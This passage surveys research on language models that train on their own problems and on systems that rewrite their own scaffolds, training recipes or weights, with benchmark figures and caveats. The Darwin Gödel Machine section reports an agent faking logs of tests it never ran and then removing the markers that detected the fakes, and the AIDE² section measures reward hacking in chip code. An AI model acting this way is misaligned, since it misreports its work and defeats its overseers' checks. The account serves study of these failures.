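When nobody knows the right answer, the model can also judge its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each request and score them against written criteria. They then trained it to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. After one, two and three rounds, the model won 10%, 15% and 20% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. Its answers also more than doubled in length, and judge models tend to rate longer answers higher, so part of the gain may reflect length rather than quality.

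Self-grading can work if recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct and, when grading them, the model accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 27 correct and 21 wrong, so 56% of the accepted answers are correct. If training makes the model reproduce that mixture, another round with an equally good judge raises the correct share of accepted answers to 79%. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.9/0.3, or 3.

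A model does not improve if its judge accepts wrong answers as readily as correct ones. The judge can get worse during training as the model learns to exploit the judge's errors. If the judge accepts 60% of wrong answers in the second round, the result is 66% instead of 79%. Each round also strengthens any misconception that the model and the judge share.

### Writing the problems as well

Absolute Zero and R-Zero, both from 2025, have a model write the problems too. They differ mainly in where the answers come from.

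Absolute Zero builds its tasks from a program, an input and the output. For example, the program might count vowels, with "banana" as the input and 3 as the output. The model writes the program and input, Python computes the output, and the software hides one of the three parts:

- In deduction, the model predicts the output from the program and input.
- In abduction, it finds an input that produces the output. "Potato" would also be correct here.
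- In induction, it writes a program from examples of inputs and outputs. Half of the examples stay hidden until the test, so a program that merely stores the visible ones fails.

The same model writes and solves the tasks. The software rejects programs that crash, use unsafe packages or give different outputs when run twice. Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged.

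*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains two separate copies of a model: a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and training treats its most common answer, called the pseudo-label, as correct, without a program to compute the answer. The method keeps a question only if three to seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label. GRPO then rewards the Solver for answers that match it.

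Both methods also train the problem-writer by RL, with a reward that depends on the solver's success rate p:

Absolute Zero: 1 − p if 0 < p < 1, and 0 otherwise

R-Zero: 1 − 2|p − ½|

| Successes in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the solver solves at least once. But Zhao and colleagues describe its target as moderate difficulty, and chance does shift the target that way. The solver often fails all eight attempts at a very hard task, which then gets no reward. For a task with a true success rate of p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 26%.

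R-Zero's formula favours questions that split the Solver's answers evenly. Huang and colleagues justify this with a result that relates how much the Solver can still learn from a question to the variance of its reward. That variance is p(1 − p), where p is the Solver's chance of answering correctly, and it is largest when p is 50%. R-Zero also penalises repetition. If a quarter of the questions in a batch are nearly identical, each of those questions loses 0.25.

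But p means different things in the two methods. In Absolute Zero it is the share of answers that Python confirms, while in R-Zero it is the share that match the most common answer. If R-Zero's Solver gives the same wrong answer five times out of ten and the right answer four times, p is 0.5. The Challenger gets the full reward for the question, and training then moves the Solver toward the wrong answer.

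### How much the two methods gained

The scores below are averages, over programming and mathematics tests for Absolute Zero and over seven mathematics tests for R-Zero:

| Method | Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Absolute Zero | Llama 3.1, 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
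| R-Zero | Qwen3, 4B | 42.6 | 49.1 |
| R-Zero | Qwen3, 8B | 48.6 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker, 3B | 26.6 | 29.3 |
| R-Zero | OctoThinker, 8B | 36.4 | 38.5 |

Absolute Zero trained a 7B coding model only on tasks about programs, yet the model's mathematics average rose from 24% to 39%. Training the problem-writer contributed little. Another 7B model scored 46.8 when Zhao and colleagues trained both the problem-writer and the solver, and 45.4 when they trained only the solver. The score fell further, to 43.8, when they stopped showing the problem-writer earlier tasks that its new ones should differ from. An independent small-scale replication, *reproducing absolute zero*, also found an improvement, of about ten percentage points on problems held back from training, although the problem-writer's reward stayed low for most of the run.

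Training the Challenger mattered more in R-Zero. According to the *R-Zero* project page, an untrained Challenger raised the 4B model's score from 42.6 to 44.4, while a trained one raised it to 48.1 in the first round. The next two rounds together added one point, and the score fell to 46.5 in the fourth. A 0.6B model did best after one round and a 1.7B model after two. The Solver trained for only 15 steps in each round. By contrast, after 200 steps, Absolute Zero's 7B and 14B models were still improving on tasks like those they trained on, while its 3B model appeared to level off.

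Huang and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero on the Qwen3 models. The 4B model scored 46.4 and the 8B model 52.7, both slightly lower than with R-Zero, though R-Zero had trained them on mathematics, the subject of the test. On the two AIME competitions, the 8B model did better with Absolute Zero than with R-Zero.

The Qwen results need some caution because the models' pretraining data may have included test problems. When other researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 test, it reproduced the rest exactly in 55% of cases, but it reproduced none on a newer test. Self-training could therefore have made some models better at recalling answers. The Llama model and the OctoThinker models, which derive from Llama, gained only two to three points. These smaller gains fit memorisation by Qwen, but also the simpler explanation that weaker models start with less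 ability for self-training to improve.

Absolute Zero's design has also worked with images. In Ahn, Lee and colleagues' *GeoX* (2026), a model writes programs that measure or count things in satellite pictures, then answers without seeing the programs' intermediate results. The method raised the average scores of two models by 1.9 and 5.5 points. However, a separate model finds the buildings or ships in each picture, and if it misses one, the program's answer can be wrong.

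### Problems with formal proofs

Wilf and colleagues also used problems written by a model, but with a much stronger check on the solutions. Their problem-writer produces a specification, a precise statement of which inputs a function must accept and what must be true of its output. The solver writes the function in the programming language Rust, with a proof that it meets the specification. A program called Verus then checks the proof, which covers every permitted input, whereas the five unit tests for the median function cover only five.

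This guarantee covers only what the specification states. If the specification requires only that the output be a sorted list, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A useful specification would also require the output to contain the same elements as the input.

The problem-writer here is not trained. It writes each new specification from a prompt that gives a target difficulty and twelve earlier specifications, labelled from easy to impossible by how often the solver succeeded. This gives only loose control over difficulty, as the solver passed 55% of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% at those meant to be hard.

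The loop began with the specifications of the same 274 human-written problems but used no human solutions. The solver then solved 66% of those problems in one attempt and 80% within ten, compared with 34% and 63% for expert iteration without new problems. On two sets of problems it had not practised, it solved 25% and 16% in one attempt, while expert iteration solved 11% of each. The gain within ten attempts is better evidence of added ability than the gain in one attempt, though ten attempts is still a modest test.

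The solver scored 21% when it received 1,000 new questions all at once and 42% when they were spread over five rounds. Questions written in later rounds can be adapted to what the solver has already learned. Raising the number of questions per round from 4,000 to 32,000 increased the score from 60% to 74%.

### Tasks found by exploring

A model that writes tasks for an agent often can't tell in advance whether they are possible. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) solved this by having the model that writes each task complete it first.

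One of their environments, AppWorld, simulates everyday apps. The problem-writer might look around an account, find an unpaid share of a bill, pay it and tick off a reminder. The software saves the state of the apps after each subtask and at the end. The problem-writer then writes the whole task as a request. The solver starts from the original state and receives only that request. It gets a reward of 1 if the apps end in the saved final state. Otherwise, its reward is the fraction of subtasks it completed.

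Partial rewards let GRPO learn from groups in which every attempt fails. If half of the failed attempts complete one subtask and half complete none, the chance that eight failures all get the same reward is 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.8%. With pass-or-fail rewards it would be 100%.

The problem-writer's reward uses R-Zero's difficulty formula, but counts only successes that the software has verified. It adds small bonuses for varied actions and for each distinct subtask. A larger share of the problem-writer's actions contributed to the final task than in a version without subtasks, even though the subtask bonus could have encouraged pointless ones.

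In the results below, the AppWorld model has 30 billion parameters and the other models have 4 billion. ALFWorld is a simulated household, and ScienceWorld is a simulated laboratory.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 7% | 25% |
| R-Zero, adapted to agents | 24% | 25% | 47% |
| Explorer-Zero | 85% | 43% | 60% |
| RL on human-written tasks | 96% | 50% | 63% |
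| Explorer-Zero, then RL on human-written tasks | 99% | 63% | 69% |

Exploring before writing tasks and rewarding subtasks both helped. On AppWorld, a version that wrote tasks without exploring reached 29%. Adding exploration raised this to 46%, and rewarding subtasks raised it to 60%. Combining Explorer-Zero with human-written tasks also did well, but this version had 200 more training steps than RL on human-written tasks alone, so some of its advantage may come from longer training. Explorer-Zero removed the need for people to write the tasks, which had taken five months for AppWorld, but people still had to build the simulated apps.

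### Turning writing into a game

Stories and summaries have no final state to compare. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, replaced the question of how good a text is with one that software can check. They call the approach reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR), and their version of it resembles the party game *Who Is the Spy?*

Five players write a summary of the same report. Four have the full report, and the fifth, the spy, has a copy with 20% of the text hidden. The players then read all five summaries and vote on who had the incomplete copy. The software knows who the spy is, so it can reward correct votes exactly. The writers' rewards depend on the votes they receive:

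spy: −β(m_s − m̄)

another player j: (β/4)(m_s − m̄) − λ(m_j − m̄)

Here m_s is the number of votes for the spy, m_j is the number for player j, and m̄ is the average for the four players with the full report. The constants β and λ set the strength of the two effects. If both are 1, and the spy gets three votes and one other player gets two, then m̄ is 0.5, the spy's reward is −2.5, the wrongly suspected player's is −0.875, and the other three players get 1.125 each. A player with the full report therefore does best by writing a summary that nobody would mistake for one written from an incomplete report.

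Ten doctoral students compared stories from models trained this way with stories from other models, without knowing which model wrote each story. On one set of prompts, they preferred the trained 4B model to its untrained version in 80% of comparisons and to an Absolute Zero model in 74%. They preferred it to a model that had learned from GPT-4o's grades in 49% of comparisons, and it avoided about $900 in grading costs.

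This is good evidence that the game improves writing, but the votes measure missing information more directly than quality. A dull summary that covers everything would attract little suspicion. Over 100 games, though, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to give lower rankings to texts whose writers received more votes. The choice of task also matters, since practising summaries improved the model's stories but a mathematical version of the game made them worse. The method still needs source texts, which in these experiments came from existing collections of reports and writing prompts.

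### Why the loops stop improving

R-Zero's pseudo-labels became less accurate as its questions became harder. Using GPT-4o's answers as the standard, Huang and colleagues found that 79% of the labels were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. With Gemini as the standard, the figures were 71%, 56% and 49%, followed by 42% in the fourth round. These estimates are uncertain because the two standards gave very different figures, but accuracy fell under both.

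Bad labels don't fully explain why performance eventually fell. The 4B model still improved in a round with 49% correct labels, while the 0.6B model lost two points in a round with 51%. Huang and colleagues suspect that a loss of variety also contributed.

The variety of a model's solutions can shrink by chance alone. If a model uses a certain method in 1% of its solutions and trains on 100 of them, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the method is missing from the training data. The model will then use it even less, and in later rounds it may disappear. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on generated data lose the rare parts of the original distribution in this way, an effect they call model collapse. A verifier doesn't prevent this loss, because it passes a hundred copies of one correct solution. Entropy collapse during RL has a similar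 effect within a single training run.

Several remedies have measurable benefits. A reliable verifier had the largest effect in Wilf and colleagues' experiments. When they trained on all solutions, including wrong ones, the score on their main test fell from 66% to 32%. Drawing new examples for the problem-writer's prompt in every round raised the share of unique questions from 29% to 45% and the test score from 55% to 66%. In R-Zero, removing the repetition penalty lowered the mathematics average from 49.1 to 45.8, and removing the filter on questions lowered it to 47.4.

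R-Zero also did better with separate models for writing and solving problems. When one model did both jobs, its labels were less accurate from the start, and its performance declined after the first round. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since the model has the same blind spots when it writes problems as when it solves them. Absolute Zero uses one model for both jobs without the same early decline, probably because its answers come from running Python code.

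Human data can also stabilize the process. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the problem-writer up to five human-written examples at a time and trains the solver on questions of medium uncertainty. Huang and colleagues instead used human data after self-training. Their 4B model scored 49.0 after training on human-labelled problems alone and 51.3 after R-Zero followed by the same problems. Mixing both kinds of data from the start worked less well than using them in sequence.

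Judges that drift are harder to fix, because there may be no reliable standard to measure them against. *J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge along with the problem-writer and solver, using pairs of answers in which the better one is fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues train writers and voters alternately, so the voters' standard stays fixed while the writers learn to meet it. The voters also have a fixed fact to learn from, the spy's identity, which a model grading its own stories lacks.

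### Whether a closed loop can add knowledge

Many people object that a model can't learn anything new from its own output. Information theory supports a version of this. Let W be the facts about the world, M the model, Y the text it generates and M′ the model after training on Y. If Y depends only on M and chance, and M′ only on M and Y, then

I(W; M′) ≤ I(W; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Training on Y cannot increase what the model reveals about the world. No amount of self-questioning will tell it the melting point of a newly made compound.

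But the inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to use information. The number 8,633 already determines its prime factors, yet finding them takes some work, while checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. A model that searches for factors, checks them and trains on the successes can get better at factoring without receiving any outside facts. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess from the rules alone. Much of what people call new knowledge in mathematics and programming likewise follows from what is already known.

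The inequality also does not apply when a checker or environment supplies information that the model lacks. Explorer-Zero's agents learn how the simulated apps respond, and Dr. Zero's models can read documents they never saw in training. The abstract of *Agent0* describes earlier self-training methods as limited by the model's inherent capabilities, and Agent0 adds tools to overcome this limit.

R-Zero comes closest to a closed loop, and its results fit the objection reasonably well. It gained most in one round, soon stopped improving, and did about as well as training on human-labelled problems, which suggests that it mainly made existing skills more reliable. The loop with formal proofs improved over more rounds and solved more problems within ten attempts. The generation–verification gap therefore answers the objection where checking is both easier than solving and independent of the model's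 own beliefs. It helps much less with a new drug, because a model can propose a molecule in seconds but a clinical trial takes years.

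## Systems that rewrite their own code, weights or training methods

Self-training changes a model's weights, but people still write the program that does the training. Some systems let a model rewrite programs, such as its own scaffold, the recipe for training another model, or code that edits its own weights. Most use a similar loop, in which a model reads a program and the program's past results, then proposes a change. The system runs the changed program on a set of tasks, scores it, and stores the program and its score in an archive. It then picks a program from the archive to change next.

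The simplest systems keep only the best program, but a larger archive helps when a change only becomes useful later. For example, a coding agent's score might fall from 60% to 58% when it gets a new search tool, because it uses the tool badly. Better instructions for the tool might then raise the score to 70%, but the system can only make that improvement if it kept the 58% version.

### A test for recursion

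Since an unchanged improver can also produce a rising score, Liu and colleagues' distinction between a program and its improver calls for a direct comparison. Give the old improver and the new one the same starting program X, the same tasks and the same amount of compute C, and check whether

score(I_new(X, C)) > score(I_old(X, C))

To compare how well the old and new versions of a system improve a program, both have to start from the same program, because later gains are usually harder to find. If the old version raised the score from 60% to 70% and the new one then raised it from 70% to 75%, the new one could still be better at making improvements. The final scores should come from tasks that neither version used during its search, and each version needs several runs, since one lucky change can decide the result of a single run.

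### Scaffolds

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, starts with a simple coding agent that can edit files and run commands. The agent can change its own tools, prompts and workflow, but not the language model it uses or the rule that picks agents from an archive of earlier agents. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, but it relies on tests instead of proofs.

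The agent's score on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. The same tasks guided the search, so 50% probably overstates the gain somewhat. But the final agent also beat the original when its developers swapped in other language models, so the improvements were not specific to one model.

Some gains were false. The agent sometimes faked logs of tests it had not run. When the developers asked the system to fix this, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect the fake logs.

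A version in which the original agent made every change reached only 39% on SWE-bench. This comparison is close to a test for recursion, and it suggests that the improved agents were better at making improvements. However, few groups can afford enough two-week runs to rule out luck.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which the company Weco AI first reported in July 2026. The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent spends a fixed budget improving the code for a task, such as training a model. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent. It can change how the research agent chooses which solution to work on, what it remembers and which solution it submits. The language models, the tasks and the rule for accepting rewrites stay fixed. The research agent sees a public score while it works,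 but the outer loop accepts a rewrite only if it raises a private score on held-out data.

In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the private score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, the product of two years of human work, scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search:

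| Agent | ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | FML-Bench (research code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0 |
| After 47 steps | 1713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7 |
| After 85 steps | 1790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9 |
| Weco's production agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6 |

The improvement over the starting agent is convincing. The final agent's lead over the production agent is clear only on ALE-Bench, where the starting agent was already slightly ahead of the production agent. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the lead is about the size of the measurement error or smaller, and the WeatherBench result comes from three attempts at a single task.

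Much of the gain probably comes from better use of the budget. The starting agent put its whole history into every prompt and always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent reads a short summary instead, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks, and divides its attempts among five strategies. It also acquired code that does nothing useful, such as a rule for avoiding lucky high scores that never changed which solution the agent submitted in the held-out runs.

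The private score was needed because, across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public score. Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on 38 cases of code for AI chips. They counted a case as hacking if the code ran faster in an isolated test but crashed or lost more than half of its speedup in a real training program. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the production agent. The final and production agents differ by only about three cases. Weco's first report gave rates of 63% for the starting agent and 34% for the final one, which The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) repeated. Both sets of figures show a large decline.

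Weco's production agent made all the rewrites in the eight-day run, so despite the paper's name, the run was not recursive in Liu and colleagues' sense. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, in which the production agent and the research agent from step 47 each tried to improve that step-47 agent, in three runs of 50 steps. They did about equally well, with average final scores of 0.782 for the production agent and 0.780 for the step-47 agent. The step-47 agent got near its final score after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each had only three runs. Nobody has shown that the self-improved agent is better at this job than the production agent.

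### Algorithms and hardware code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to an algorithm and automatic tests to score them. Google used it to improve a set of kernels, small programs that carry out basic operations on AI chips. The kernels ran 23% faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. A program that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so these kernels must have accounted for only about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres, and it simplified a circuit for a future chip.

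These savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but they don't compound quickly. Ten successive savings of 1% would shorten training by slightly less than 10%. They also make a model cheaper to train without making it better at proposing changes. AlphaEvolve doesn't change its own search program, so it hasn't passed the test for recursion. A later version could use a better Gemini model, but DeepMind described the gains so far as moderate and said this feedback took months.

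### Training recipes

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch in March 2026. A coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the loss on held-out text falls. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a post on a personal website, reports that Karpathy's own run included 700 experiments. Karpathy reported that about 20 of the changes helped and that they also worked on a larger model. Together they cut the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. The transfer matters because, with 700 attempts, some changes will look good on the same held-out text by chance. Autoresearch does not get better at research, because the agent never changes.

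LM2LM, from October 2026, tries to train that skill. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, used RL to train Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to the training of other language models. The natural reward is the measured gain,

g = b − ℓ

where b is the loss with the standard recipe and ℓ is the loss with the change. But RL might need 25,600 proposals, and testing one can take 45 GPU-hours. The total would be about 1.15 million GPU-hours, or more than $16 million.

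LM2LM therefore has another model, GPT-6 Sol, predict the gain after reading the results of 100 real experiments. The prediction serves as the reward. Three times during training, the researchers ran some of the proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the real results to the predictor's records, which brought the total to 200 experiments. They then tested proposals by actually training models in settings that were not used for RL:

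| Proposer | Average gain, standard models | Harmful proposals | Average gain, diffusion models | Harmful proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.9 | 70% | −4.2 | 60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 experiments in its prompt | 4.0 | 41% | 4.0 | 14% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 53% | 2.0 | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 experiments in its prompt | 6.2 | 30% | 4.9 | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM | 17.1 | 39% | 7.1 | 8% |

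Gains for standard models are measured in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, and gains for diffusion models, which can fill in several parts of a text at once, in hundredths of a nat per token. In a separate experiment that used no records from the Qwen3 family, the trained proposer still gained 53.7 on Qwen3 models, compared with 21.6 for GPT-6 Sol with experiments in its prompt. Producing the training data cost about $40,000, and RL brought the total to $56,000. The 300 experiments for the prompts alone cost $60,000.

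Updating the predictor with results from real experiments prevented false gains. Without these updates, its accuracy at choosing the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In one case, it overrated a harmful change to the optimizer for NanoChat, a small open model, and the share of NanoChat proposals with this kind of change rose from 30% to 79%. With the first update, which included a real test of the change, the share fell to 8%.

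LM2LM meets part of the test for recursion. When the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3.8-27B made the same number of proposals for the same unfamiliar tasks, the trained version's proposals were much better. But the proposals improved other, smaller models. To be fully recursive, Qwen3.8-27B would have to improve its own training and produce a successor that proposes even better changes.

### Weights

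*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduces SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own fine-tuning examples from a new text and can choose settings such as the learning rate. An ordinary training program then updates the weights. RL rewards the model for writing material that leads to better results after the update.

In one experiment with SEAL, a model had to answer questions about passages it could no longer see. It answered 33% correctly without training on them, 40% after training on the passages and notes it had written before RL, and 47% when it wrote the notes after RL. The model therefore became better at producing its own updates, as the test requires. However, SEAL discards the updated weights after each episode, as Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Editing*, so what the model learns from one text doesn't help with the next. People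 also designed the RL that improved the note-writing.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the training program in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its weights, its graded answers to math problems and a Python session in which it could not compute gradients. In the first protocol, the model compared its internal activity when it finished an answer with its activity when it ran out of tokens. It then slightly reduced this difference in one layer, which raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

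A second protocol tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In eight sessions the model submitted three edits and withdrew from the other five. The best edit, which raised one setting by 0.5 in all layers of a certain type, increased accuracy by 6.6 points. Fewer answers then ran out of tokens, so the model may have improved more at finishing its answers than at mathematics. A larger token limit might recover some of the same answers. Among smaller models, the 2-billion-parameter one made no edit, the 4-billion one withdrew its edits after they reduced its score to zero, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

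Fan and colleagues report that accuracy rose over the eight sessions and never fell, but every session began with the original weights. The sessions were therefore eight attempts by the same improver and provide no evidence about recursive self-improvement.

In Zhang and Li's system, SELFWRITE, the edited model writes the next edit. In each generation, eight sessions each produce a candidate edit, and the system keeps the one with the largest gain on 500 hidden problems. The gains over five generations were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points. Some of this improvement may be luck. If the measured gain of a useless edit typically varied by 0.7 points, the best of eight useless edits would appear to gain about one point. Accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems, which were not used for selection, is better evidence, and it rose from 76.3% to 77.8%.

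The gains may have shrunk because the model found the easiest edits first, so they don't show that it became worse at improving weights. To test for recursion, Zhang and Li would need to compare edits written by the original model and an edited model for the same weights.

### What the improvements cost

All these systems spend compute on changes that they later reject. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured this compute for agents with fixed weights. They ran six methods with two language models on 105 software tasks and 89 terminal tasks, scored each task before the agent could learn from it, and counted every token. The simplest learning method kept a single note of up to 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, it revised the note if any recent task had failed, but it never tested whether the revision helped.

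| Method | What it changes | Average accuracy | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Nothing | 54.5% | 0.93 billion |
| ReasoningBank | Stored lessons | 53.6% | 1.00 billion |
| EvoSkill | Reusable skills | 55.4% | 3.04 billion |
| RRSI | Scaffold | 54.9% | 2.73 billion |
| Meta-Harness | Scaffold | 57.1% | 2.55 billion |
| One short note | The note | 59.2% | 0.95 billion |

The note did at least as well as Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI in every setting and used 66–71% fewer tokens on average. Verification, which meant rerunning old tasks to check new versions, accounted for 75% of the tokens used for self-improvement by Meta-Harness, 78% by EvoSkill and 94% by RRSI. On the terminal tasks with one of the models, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to re-evaluate versions it had already kept and 182 million on the tasks themselves.

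A good scaffold could still save tokens overall if it were used for longer. In the same setting, Meta-Harness used 184 million tokens on the tasks, compared with 214 million for the note, but it used another 578 million to improve itself. If the saving per task stayed the same and no further updates were needed, it would take about 1,700 tasks to save that many tokens. The agents in this study had only 89 terminal tasks, and they started afresh after every 15 software tasks. The accuracy figures are also uncertain. Meta-Harness solved 69 of the 89 terminal tasks in this setting, compared with 70 for the note. But the study shows that a method that uses many tokens needs to outperform a short note, as well as an agent that learns nothing.

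Faster verification is one possible solution. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) describes ELITE, a system from November 2026 that compares the code of several rewrites and merges the compatible parts without running each one on the benchmark tasks. ELITE reached 85.6% on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Pro, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took about nine times as long. Verification is harder when no benchmark exists. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI at Stanford, told Der Spiegel that verification is the real gap on the way to autonomous systems (quoted in Schlak (2026), *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*).

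In a September 2026 survey also called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. They find no proof of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The results of the Darwin Gödel Machine, LM2LM and SEAL are consistent with this. Each gives some evidence that a system got better at making improvements, but none shows improvement speeding up over several generations. Showing that would take many repeated runs, and Srikanth and colleagues already consider a conclusive version of their ignition test prohibitively expensive.

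## How much AI research AI systems now do

In everyday research at AI companies, people and models divide the work less rigidly than in automated loops such as AIDE² and AlphaEvolve. A researcher picks a question, hands parts of the work to coding agents and decides what to do with the results. Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on this kind of work in 2026. Many of them count activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent runtime, and don't directly measure how much sooner a better model arrives.

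### Code at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic counts only lines it can trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because its records have gaps and ordinary software generated some of the lines not traced to Claude.

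The figure doesn't measure the human work behind each line. An engineer might describe a change, reject two versions and correct the third, and nearly every line would still count as Claude's. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that Anthropic's developers must check the code line by line because the model too often invents something that doesn't work. Anthropic also has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. The company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai.

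The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and judged the results weak evidence, citing the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

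### Experiments and research decisions

Anthropic gives each new model the same optimisation test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

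This is strong evidence that Claude became much better at a well-defined part of research. But the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and code that experts have already optimised can be sped up far less. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speedup of real training.

A second test measures how well models choose the next step in research. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

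The researchers had made a poor choice in all of these cases, so 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, Mythos Preview would have the better idea about 24% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because the models faced the same moments, but the difference is only about 17 moments.

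In April 2026 Anthropic also reported that Claude agents had run a whole safety research project. They studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The measure was the share of a performance gap that a method closes:

share closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. With a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 80%, for example, a result of 70% would close half the gap. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

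The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents had roughly ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, assuming a normal working week. The project shows that agents can search effectively for a high score on a research problem. But their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, which suggests that some of what they found was specific to the test.

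Selected projects like this one can't show what share of research AI systems do in general. In a July note on measuring AI's contribution, METR (2026) warned that companies' reports are biased towards successes.

### The work that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and organised them into a hierarchy of 542 task types. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the result on a six-level scale from Epoch AI.

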